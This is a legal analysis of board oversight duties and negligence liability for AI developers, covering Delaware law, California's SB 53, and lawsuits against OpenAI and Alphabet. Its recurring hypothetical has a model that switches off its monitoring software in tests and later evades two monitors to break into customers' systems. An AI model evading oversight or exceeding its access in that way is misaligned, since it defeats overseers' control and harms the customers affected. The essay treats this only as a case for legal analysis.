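AI developers face the same choice about what to write down when tests of a new model turn up something worrying and managers want to go ahead anyway. In a hypothetical case, a Delaware company wants to use its newest model internally to write code and run experiments. In tests, the model switched off the software monitoring it in 4 of 1,000 long tasks. The safety team can't explain why and asks for two months to find out, which managers estimate would cost $200 million. The managers propose to start now and add a second monitor, which caught 99% of simulated attempts to evade it, and the board agrees. Months later, the model gets past both monitors and breaks into customers' computer systems. The customers lose $3 billion, the company pays them $1 billion to settle, and shareholders bring a derivative suit against the directors.

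### A vote to go ahead

Managers make many decisions like this without asking the board, but these directors voted, so the business judgment rule applies. To show gross negligence, the shareholders would look for an important question that nobody asked, as Trans Union's shareholders did.

One such question is how many tasks the model would run. The model switched off its monitoring in four of 1,000 test tasks, and a second monitor catches 99% of such attempts. If the company runs 50,000 long tasks a day and the model behaves as it did in the tests, it will switch off its monitoring about 200 times a day, and the second monitor will miss about two of those attempts. A board that saw only the two rates would not have understood the risk it was accepting.

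A well-informed board would have received a written report containing that calculation before the meeting. It would also cover what the tests could not show, such as whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and include the safety team's objection in the team's own words. Directors would ask where the $200 million came from, whether a small trial would be cheaper than a full delay, and what result would make managers stop. The minutes would record the answers and the board's reasons, with the report attached, much as Justice Jacobs thought Disney's committee should have attached its spreadsheet.

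The directors could probably win with much less. A short written report and a real discussion would be far more than Trans Union's board had. Section 141(e) would let them rely on the managers' account of the second monitor, though they could hardly rely on a safety team that had told them it did not understand the problem. Their decision had a rational purpose, and an exculpation clause would rule out damages even for gross negligence. The fuller record might end the lawsuit sooner, but the customers could use it against the company.

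### A warning the board received

The shareholders would probably plead an oversight claim, because an exculpation clause would not block it. They might argue that the board had no system for hearing about safety. Delaware courts expect the most from directors on "mission-critical" risks, those central to the company's business, as food safety was at Blue Bell. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an analysis of AI systems that improve themselves, describes safety and control as plausibly mission-critical, though no court has yet agreed. A developer that sells only access to its models would find it hard to argue that they are not. But this board clearly heard about the problem, and if a committee received regular safety reports, that would defeat the argument that the board had no system.

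The shareholders would then have to show that the test result was a red flag and that the directors ignored it. But the directors responded by approving a second monitor. In the door-plug case, Zurn did not treat reports of a persistent problem as red flags while Boeing's managers were working on it, and a judge might well say the same here. The claim would be much stronger if a later report had shown the model getting past the second monitor and the board had done nothing.

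The complaint would need detailed facts about what information reached the directors and when, how it related to the break-in, and why their response showed they knew they were neglecting their duty. To sue without first asking the board to do so, the shareholders would normally have to show that at least half the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability or were not independent of someone who did. Most of their evidence would have to come from the board's papers, and minutes recording only that directors "discussed the test results and approved additional monitoring" would give them little of it.

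Officers can face oversight claims too. The Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers must watch for problems in their own areas and report serious warnings upward. If the head of research had cut the safety team's objection from the board's report, the directors would have a better defense, but the omission would weaken the head of research's own defense.

Developers also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, so software may determine which warnings reach a human. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that this changes the evidence in oversight cases but not the standard of bad faith. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that the software never produced, but they can consciously ignore signs that the software is failing, such as an unexplained fall in alerts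 or a whistleblower's complaint about something it missed. The 4-in-1,000 result is such a sign. The shareholders' best reason for calling it a red flag is that it casts doubt on the monitoring the board would depend on for every later warning.

### When a safety concern becomes a legal duty

Even a clear warning may not be enough to make directors liable if it concerns only business risk. SolarWinds's directors won partly because the shareholders could not identify a law that required better security. If no law governs how a developer monitors its models, accepting a failure rate of 4 in 1,000 also looks like a business judgment, however dangerous the model is. The SolarWinds judge left open the possibility of liability for business risk in an extreme case. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that AI might be such a case,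 but no Delaware court has yet applied that exception.

States have begun to turn some of these concerns into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its final form in March 2026, takes effect a year after California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, explains that New York copied much of California's wording but set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has enacted a similar law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

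| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| **Write and publish** | A frontier framework, with a yearly review, and a report on each new model by the time of its release | Much the same |
| **Follow** | The company's own framework | The company's own framework |
| **Send to the state** | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours; a statement of who owns the company |
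| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Main enforcer** | State attorney general | State attorney general |

Developers must have a framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws address catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. This definition excludes many ordinary harms from chatbots, but it might well cover the fictional company's break-in.

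Neither law specifies how safe a model must be. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company reviews risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. The company decides how to address each subject and must then follow its framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the California law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, but that it also gives government bodies the power to check the companies' claims.

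Whether the board's vote is legal therefore depends on what the company had promised. Suppose its framework said that it would not use a model extensively until staff had explained any attempt to disable monitoring. By voting to go ahead, the directors would cause the company to violate California law. The fine could not exceed $1 million, far less than the $200 million that a delay would cost. But directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly break the law because it is profitable. If they knew about the promise, shareholders could accuse them of bad faith and seek the $1 billion that the company paid its customers.

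If the framework said only that managers would "take appropriate steps" after a worrying test, adding a second monitor would arguably qualify. The vote would then break no promise, and the risk would look like business risk again. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company can also weaken a specific promise before the board votes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication limits this somewhat, since customers, employees and legislators can read the change and ask why the company made it.

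Some violations would do little to help shareholders in a lawsuit. A company that forgot to send California its quarterly summary would have broken the law, but the missing summary would not have caused the break-in. Under the 2026 Boeing ruling, shareholders would need to show that the company skipped a test or safeguard it had promised, and that this was connected to the incident.

SB 53 also affects what directors know. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director who has received such a report can't easily claim ignorance. Shareholders may never see it, however. California exempts several kinds of safety report from its public records law, and Delaware's list of documents that shareholders can inspect covers what directors received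 in connection with an action by the board or a committee, so a report the board never acted on may not qualify.

Federal law could also remove these duties. The White House wants a federal law to replace differing state rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker requirements, some legal risks would become business risks again, and courts would again defer to directors' decisions about them.

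### How exposed are the directors?

The Stanford analysis argues that boards already face a real risk of liability if their companies' AI systems can change their own code or training, and get better at doing so with each version, with few steps that require human approval. Managers might turn off permanent logs to make such a system faster, or let a model deploy its own code without a second check. Both choices save money but make the system harder to supervise. Because these are deliberate economic choices, the analysis argues, a shareholder could more easily show that the resulting lack of oversight was deliberate too.

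This step is weaker than the rest of the argument. The business judgment rule normally protects a deliberate decision to spend less on monitoring, so shareholders would need more than a cost-saving motive to show bad faith. Even on this analysis, a governance failure alone is not enough. Its best case is a board whose advisers said that particular design choices would make the system impossible to monitor, and which went ahead without demanding adequate controls. Shareholders would then have a strong complaint, but few boards are likely to receive such blunt advice in writing.

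It also recommends that a company's chief lawyer describe self-improving AI to the board as a matter of legal compliance and safety, not as a business risk. This is good advice for getting directors to take the danger seriously, but it increases their legal exposure, because the lawyer's memo would later help shareholders prove that the board knew of a legal duty. According to the analysis, a board whose lawyer never mentioned SB 53 has a governance problem, while one that heard about the law and ignored it has a bad faith problem. Directors are safest if they hear about the law and follow it, but if they don't follow it, they may be better off if their lawyer never mentioned it.

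According to *Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder et al., 2026), directors and officers in the United States are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they took part or completely neglected their supervisory duties. A board with a safety committee, regular reports and a framework that managers appear to follow would be hard to sue successfully, even after a serious accident. A company that has adopted powerful AI without any of these safeguards is more exposed. The Stanford analysis suggests that a logistics firm whose scheduling software rewrites itself overnight might make a clearer test case than a leading AI laboratory. But such a firm usually falls outside SB 53, so its shareholders would have to identify another law that it broke.

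No Delaware court has resolved the disagreement. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that none had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk. *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Akerman, also found no final decision, and no later ruling was publicly known by early December 2026.

### The suit against Alphabet's board

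The closest thing to a test is a derivative suit that a shareholder, Phil Rosen, filed in federal court in California on November 11, 2026, against 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The 74-page complaint alleges that the defendants let Google train AI on pirated books, copied images and music, and recordings of people's voices while telling investors that the company developed AI responsibly (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*). Rosen wants damages for Alphabet, the return of executives' pay, and changes to how the board oversees copyright and privacy compliance. Alphabet had not responded by November 29.

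In the complaint, the shareholder treats earlier lawsuits as red flags. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports that the complaint cites copyright cases against Google from 2023 and 2024 and a $100 million settlement of an earlier biometric privacy case. The shareholder also accuses the defendants of bad faith for following an "ask forgiveness not approval" approach. Law360 covered the complaint in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

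Rosen can accuse Alphabet's board of approving an unlawful business, not merely a risky one, because copyright and biometric privacy laws already exist. Shareholders worried about AI safety usually lack that advantage. The directors can still answer that they did not believe the business was unlawful. Courts have accepted some AI training as fair use, an exception to copyright, and a director who relied in good faith on legal advice to that effect was not knowingly breaking the law. A pending lawsuit is only an accusation, which is weaker evidence than a regulator's finding or a warning from the company's own lawyers.

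The complaint also links the alleged concealment to Alphabet's share buybacks, which totaled $169.6 billion between April 2023 and November 2025. If concealing legal risks had inflated the share price by only 1%, Alphabet would have overpaid by about $1.7 billion. Proving that would take evidence of how much the risks were worth and what investors already knew, which may be difficult because the copyright suits were public.

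Rosen expects to find more evidence once he can demand documents, but a court will probably consider a motion to dismiss first. Apple's directors face a similar suit over copyrighted training material, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. Neither case is about whether a board ignored a dangerous model, so even a shareholder victory would not settle how courts should treat the fictional company's vote.

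### Public benefit corporations

Unlike Alphabet, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Public benefit corporations are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit that they must pursue. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter.

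Under the same section, directors satisfy their duties in striking that balance if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that accepted the two-month delay would therefore have strong protection against shareholders who wanted the $200 million. An ordinary corporation's board could defend the delay as a way to avoid later losses, but a public benefit corporation's board could also defend it as putting other people's safety first.

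Section 365 equally protects a board that goes ahead. Some sensible people would accept the second monitor, so a court would be unlikely to overturn an informed vote for it. A failure to strike the right balance also does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of an exculpation clause, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The people whose interests the board must weigh cannot enforce the duty, because the statute expressly provides that directors owe them no duty on account of those interests.

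OpenAI has promised to hold its directors to a stricter rule. Because a charity controlled the business, OpenAI needed Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, not to oppose its reorganization in October 2025. It committed that on safety and security issues, the new company's directors would consider only its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The charity kept the power to appoint and remove those directors. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

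If the fictional company had made this promise, its board could not have weighed the $200 million as a loss to shareholders, and minutes showing that it had done so would be evidence against the board. Directors might still argue that the mission required speed, because a company that falls behind has less influence over how the technology develops. The mission is broad enough to make that argument credible, so the promise may change the reasons recorded in the minutes more than it changes the decision. The promise does give the attorney general something definite to enforce. Shareholders could cite it as evidence of what the directors knew they were supposed to consider, but their claim would still be for harm to the company.

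### Who can sue, and who gets the money

In Delaware, shareholders who bring a derivative suit generally must have owned shares when the alleged wrong took place. Almost anyone can buy stock in Alphabet, but after OpenAI's reorganization, the charity held about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Many of these shareholders depend on the company for their jobs or business, or hope to sell their shares at a high price, so they have little wish to sue.

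Shareholders who sue over the balance that section 365 requires must also collectively own at least 2% of the company. In a private company worth $500 billion, that is about $10 billion of stock. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. The threshold should not apply to an ordinary oversight claim, which does not depend on the balancing duty, but directors might argue that a complaint about safety and revenue is really about the balance between them.

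Anthropic's plan to list its shares would make such suits easier to bring. Its October 2026 filing gives public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). A trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock elects most of the board. Chancellor Allen argued that shareholders who want better judgment should elect better directors, but this argument applies poorly to investors who cannot elect a majority. They choose to buy on those terms, but a lawsuit would be one of their few ways to hold the board to account. However, the rule on prior ownership would bar people who buy at the listing from suing over earlier safety decisions.

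Alphabet's investors have a similar problem because its directors and officers hold 54.3% of the votes, according to the complaint that Bot Mutiny summarizes. SpaceX, whose AI division is another leading developer, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock to bring a derivative suit.

The company receives any damages, no matter who sues. If Rosen wins, the money will go to Alphabet, and the authors and voice actors whose work is at issue will have to rely on their own lawsuits. In the fictional case, the customers lost $3 billion and recovered $1 billion. Shareholders could seek that $1 billion from the directors on the company's behalf, along with legal costs and lost business, but not the customers' remaining $2 billion in losses. The directors' insurance would run out long before it covered $1 billion.

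Oversight liability therefore deters a board only from allowing harm that also causes the company losses. If nobody can trace a cyberattack to the company's model, or if contracts limit what customers can claim, the company loses little and its shareholders have little to sue for. Bankruptcy is a partial exception, because a bankrupt company's creditors, who may include people it injured, can benefit from its claims against its directors. However, a disaster large enough to bankrupt a leading developer would cause far greater losses than any group of directors could pay.

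### Outside auditors by the end of the year

Boards will soon have another source of information about safety. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement an agreement the companies signed with President Trump in September.

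A favorable auditor's report could help directors considerably. It would be some evidence that the board had made a good-faith effort, as KPMG's report was for AmSouth's directors, and section 141(e) would normally let the board rely on it.

An unfavorable audit would be harder to dismiss than the reports in the Boeing case, in which managers described their own problems and progress. If an outside auditor told the fictional board that the second monitor was inadequate, the directors could not claim that management's optimism was their only evidence. The audit's value will depend on what the auditor may examine, who chooses the auditor, and whether managers or lawyers can soften the findings before directors see them.

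The agreement is voluntary, so missing the deadline would not by itself break the law. But SB 53 requires a frontier framework to describe how the company uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. If a company writes the new audits into its framework, California law will require it to carry them out, and a board that knowingly cancels one to save time could face a claim about legal risk.

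## How negligence law applies to AI developers' safety decisions

Directors may be hard to sue over a dangerous model, but the company that built it has less protection. The customers in the fictional break-in could sue it for negligence, and a jury would have to decide what a reasonably careful developer would have done. A teenager's death led to the case most likely to test how courts treat a developer's safety record.

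### A week of testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI disputes their account, and no court has decided whether it is true.

Much of their *First Amended Complaint* concerns what the chatbot wrote to him, but part of it concerns how OpenAI released the model. The parents allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on May 14, and moved GPT-4o's launch forward to May 13. They also allege that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The complaint quotes an employee saying that colleagues had planned the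 launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". It also quotes OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks, as admitting that the testing was "squeezed".

The complaint attributes the one-week figure to "reports", so the figure is second-hand for now. Later suits repeat it, including Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), but repetition does not make it better supported. The test plans and messages that could confirm or refute it would be in OpenAI's files.

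OpenAI answered in November 2025 that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release, according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company also argues that Raine misused the chatbot and that his death had other causes. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also invokes Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) notes substantial doubts about whether that law covers text that an AI system generates itself.

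The two accounts of the testing are compatible, because a model can pass every test if the tests leave out the situation that later matters. The parents argue that this is what happened. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question and recorded one answer. In August 2025, OpenAI published results for longer conversations, and the same model scored 73.5%. The parents infer that OpenAI had originally relied almost entirely on single questions. They say their son eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with the chatbot. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

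### What the haste would prove

In *Van Gorkom*, the rushed meeting was itself a breach, because the directors had a duty to inform themselves before deciding. Under negligence law, a rushed test can create liability only if it misses something and someone is injured as a result. Raine's parents need to persuade a jury that a careful developer would have tested long conversations, that the results would have led it to change or delay the model, and that their son would then probably have lived.

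If the parents are reading the published scores correctly, the first of these is plausible. OpenAI had given GPT-4o a memory and encouraged people to talk to it at length, so testing long conversations was an obvious step. But jurors must judge the company by what developers knew in spring 2024, and a test published fifteen months later does not prove that a careful company would have run it then. OpenAI's public defense is most specific on the last point, causation.

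The documents about how OpenAI wanted the model to behave may matter more than the testing schedule. According to the complaint, guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave. Under the new document, the model was supposed to offer crisis resources but "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

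The parents say that OpenAI made these changes to keep people using the product. A more sympathetic explanation is that a flat refusal can leave a distressed person feeling more alone. The February revision also told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. A record of the internal discussion could be decisive. It would be good evidence of reasonable care if it showed that staff consulted clinicians and compared the dangers of refusing with those of continuing. If it showed that they mainly discussed how long people stayed in the app, it would resemble the evidence that Ford's managers had put savings ahead of safety.

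OpenAI's monitoring logs could also help either side. The complaint says that an automated system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI could cite the system as a precaution, but the parents can use its output to argue that OpenAI could have recognized the danger and intervened. They point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted books, to show that OpenAI knew how to build stronger safeguards.

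Both sides rely on the chat transcripts. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the parents quoted selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Few negligence cases have such a complete record of what happened to the victim, but the transcripts do not show how OpenAI made its decisions.

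### No verdict yet

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raine case with eleven others. Judge Stephen Murphy paused all twelve until a single judge could take over. OpenAI supported this, while the Raines opposed it. Coordination avoids twelve separate disputes over the same documents, but it can delay a family who sued first. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* confirms that the cases will be heard in San Francisco.

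*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four new private suits in San Francisco in one week of October. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected these suits to join the same proceeding. No verdict in any of these cases was publicly known by early December 2026.

An earlier suit against Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, got further. A federal judge in Florida let most of the family's claims proceed in 2025 and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't show how a jury would assess a developer's testing.

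Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. The states cite insufficient safety testing and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of the company's computing power to safety research. In such a case, a published assurance can itself be the wrongful act. The same test score might therefore help a developer show reasonable care to a jury in an injured user's suit, but hurt it when a state argues that the score misled the public.

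The October suits also raise concerns about AI agents that commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Of the claims in all these cases, that one is the most similar to the fictional company's break-in.

### A debate about calling the police

The clearest example of a recorded internal disagreement comes from a different set of cases, which concern an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, the attacker killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account months earlier. The company has said it considered alerting the police about her at the time but did not (Associated Press, 2026).

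Victims' families and survivors have sued, and their complaints describe the decision in more detail. OpenAI's automated system allegedly flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". According to the plaintiffs in a suit covered by Courthouse News, about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and suggested contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders refused. The attacker then opened a second account. Altman apologized in April, shortly before the plaintiffs filed further suits that Michigan Public (2026) described. OpenAI has admitted that there was a discussion, but the number of employees who wanted to call the police and the leaders' refusal are still allegations.

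If the allegations are true, the plaintiffs will have little trouble showing that OpenAI knew about the danger, but they may have more trouble showing that it had a duty to act. Choi explains that people generally have no duty to stop someone else from doing harm, with exceptions such as when they have custody of that person or have increased the danger themselves. California made another exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which requires a therapist to take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. A court would have to extend that rule far to cover a chatbot company whose user had named no victim. The plaintiffs can also argue that ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely, which would bring the case closer to ordinary negligence.

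Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI is already arguing, in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the employees' alleged warnings would make it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known.

Even with a duty to act, calling the police is not always the careful choice. If reviewers had to report 1,000 users to catch one who was planning an attack, the other 999 might have armed officers at the door because of something they typed. After the attack, OpenAI said that the account had not met its threshold for contacting the police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. A threshold written in advance helps show that the company had considered this trade-off. But jurors could decide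 that it was too high, or that this account met it. The employees' reasons would then be important evidence, since a specific explanation of why this user stood out would be hard to dismiss as hindsight.

A company that never reviewed flagged conversations would have had no such debate to disclose. The plaintiffs would then have had to prove that a careful developer would have reviewed them, which is harder than proving that OpenAI's staff reviewed them and were alarmed.

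### When a few companies set the custom

Industry custom is a useful guide to reasonable care when there are many operators, as with barges or hospitals, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. They compete closely and release new models every few months. If none of them tested long conversations before a release, the test might have been impractical, or they might all have been in a hurry. *The T.J. Hooper* allows a jury to find a whole industry careless, but the plaintiff would need an expert to explain what the companies should have done, and many qualified people work for those companies.

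Frontier frameworks provide some of this evidence. Developers usually escape liability for a criminal's misuse of their models if the misuse was unforeseeable. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, many developers publicly acknowledge that serious misuse is possible, which makes it harder for them to claim later that it was unforeseeable. A framework can also show that a precaution is practical. If one developer promises to test whether its models can evade monitoring, its competitors cannot easily argue that such a test is impractical.

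A framework is weaker evidence that a precaution was sufficient. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and a court has no reason to assume that they meet the standard of reasonable care. Following the framework helps the company show that it did what it had planned, but the plan itself is still open to criticism.

Guidance from a neutral body might carry more weight. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It gives organizations voluntary guidance on governing, identifying, measuring and managing the risks of their AI systems. Choi thinks that useful government standards could help courts decide what is unreasonable, and that complying with them could be persuasive evidence of care, though not automatic proof. But he criticizes the NIST framework for listing broad values such as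 safety and fairness while leaving the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". According to the framework, experts also do not agree on how to measure these risks reliably. The fictional company could follow the framework conscientiously and still not know whether disabling its monitoring in 4 of 1,000 test tasks was acceptable.

Choi suggests that courts should expect an AI developer's engineers to know the techniques that reasonably careful engineers use, but not the latest research that few people have put into practice. In the Raine case, experts would probably argue about whether reasonably careful engineers were already using long-conversation testing in early 2024.

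Published test results can help answer such questions if the test resembled the way people use the product. Results published after an accident are also useful to plaintiffs. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove earlier carelessness, because allowing this would discourage repairs. Many courts do not apply this rule to later tests and investigations, so OpenAI may not be able to use it to keep the 73.5% score from a jury.

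### Breaking a promise to be careful

A company is not negligent merely because it broke its own safety rules. Frontier AI safety frameworks are now a partial exception in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow them. The state's evidence code presumes that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

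Suppose the fictional company had promised not to use a model extensively until its staff could explain any attempt to disable monitoring. Its customers could argue that the company broke this promise, and that the break-in was the kind of disaster SB 53 was meant to prevent. If the judge agreed, the company would have to justify its decision to go ahead. The customers would still have to prove that keeping the promise would have prevented the break-in. A rule that Choi describes might also block their claims. Many courts dismiss negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost profits, and leave the parties to rely on their contracts. Customers whose equipment or data the model destroyed would have a stronger claim than those who only lost sales.

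Raine's parents allege that OpenAI treated its Preparedness Framework, an early frontier framework, as an afterthought when it released GPT-4o. This allegation will probably help them less. SB 53 did not exist in 2024, and the framework dealt with catastrophes such as biological attacks, not conversations about suicide. The allegation may make OpenAI look careless in general, but the parents need to show a lapse that contributed to their son's death.

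A vague safety framework protects a developer less against negligence claims than against claims that it broke its commitments, because competitors' frameworks can supply a more specific standard. If three developers commit to delaying a release when a model disables its monitoring, and a fourth promises only "appropriate steps", a jury can measure the fourth developer's conduct against the other three's commitments.

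### Should liability depend on carelessness?

Scholars disagree about whether negligence is the right liability rule for AI developers, and the choice of rule would affect how much documenting safety decisions helps a developer defend against liability.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because a developer captures only some of the benefits of its model. Suppose a model provides $10 billion in benefits to society, including $1 billion for its developer, but causes $2 billion in unavoidable harm. Society is $8 billion better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and might never release it. Under negligence, the developer would pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

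The weakness of negligence law is that plaintiffs may be unable to find out what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to address this. If a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly violates legitimate expectations of safety, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of a specific mistake. The idea has a precedent in *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passerby. The English court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so the warehouse owner had to explain what had happened.

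A case about a model that breaks into customers' computers would be a good candidate for this doctrine. Raine's parents might also be able to invoke it, because deliberately encouraging or aiding a suicide is a crime in California. The doctrine probably would not apply to a model that gave a criminal ordinary technical advice.

The doctrine could make good records considerably more valuable. Take a $100 million claim, with invented figures. Under ordinary negligence, a judge dismisses 60% of cases against a developer with no safety records, because the plaintiffs cannot identify a mistake, and the plaintiffs win half of the rest. The developer's expected cost is

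0.40 × 0.50 × $100 million = $20 million.

A developer with detailed records gives plaintiffs more to work with, so 80% of cases reach a jury, but the records persuade more jurors and the plaintiffs win only 30% of the time:

0.80 × 0.30 × $100 million = $24 million.

Keeping records costs this developer $4 million. If the malfunction doctrine let every case reach a jury, the expected cost would be $50 million without records and $30 million with them. The developer could no longer win by leaving plaintiffs without proof, so it would want evidence of its own care. The doctrine would create this incentive only for misbehavior blatant enough to trigger it, and only if jurors can tell good testing from bad.

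Ramakrishnan would also let people recover economic or emotional losses when a model does something that would be serious wrongdoing if a human did it. This would help customers whose only loss was sales. But he does not think lawsuits alone can govern AI, and he wants government bodies or credible independent experts to check how developers investigate risks before anyone gets hurt.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues for strict liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. He objects that courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the defendant left out a particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have carried on the activity at all. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a developer may take every known precaution and still be wrong to release it. The fictional company's staff could not explain why the model disabled its monitoring, so the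 customers might struggle to name the safeguard the company should have used. They could argue that waiting two months was itself a reasonable precaution, which suggests that negligence is more flexible than Weil's objection implies. But that argument would fail if two months of research would probably have found nothing.

Under strict liability, a record of careful deliberation would not excuse the developer, though it might help the company avoid punitive damages. Weil also wants punitive damages for a different purpose. Some AI disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot fully deter them. He would make developers pay for that risk when they cause a smaller accident of a related kind. Suppose a deployment has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected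 loss from the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer bear it through the smaller accident, a court would have to award

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion.

This would give developers a strong reason to avoid the gamble, but also a strong reason not to document the risk. The award depends on the chance of catastrophe, and a plaintiff would look for that figure in the developer's own analysis. If an engineer had put it at 1 in 1,000, the award would rise to $100 billion, so few companies would let anyone write such an estimate down. Weil also favors compulsory insurance, which might help because an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that will not show its analysis. American courts could in theory already apply strict liability to AI by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a town, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant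 to add new activities to that category.

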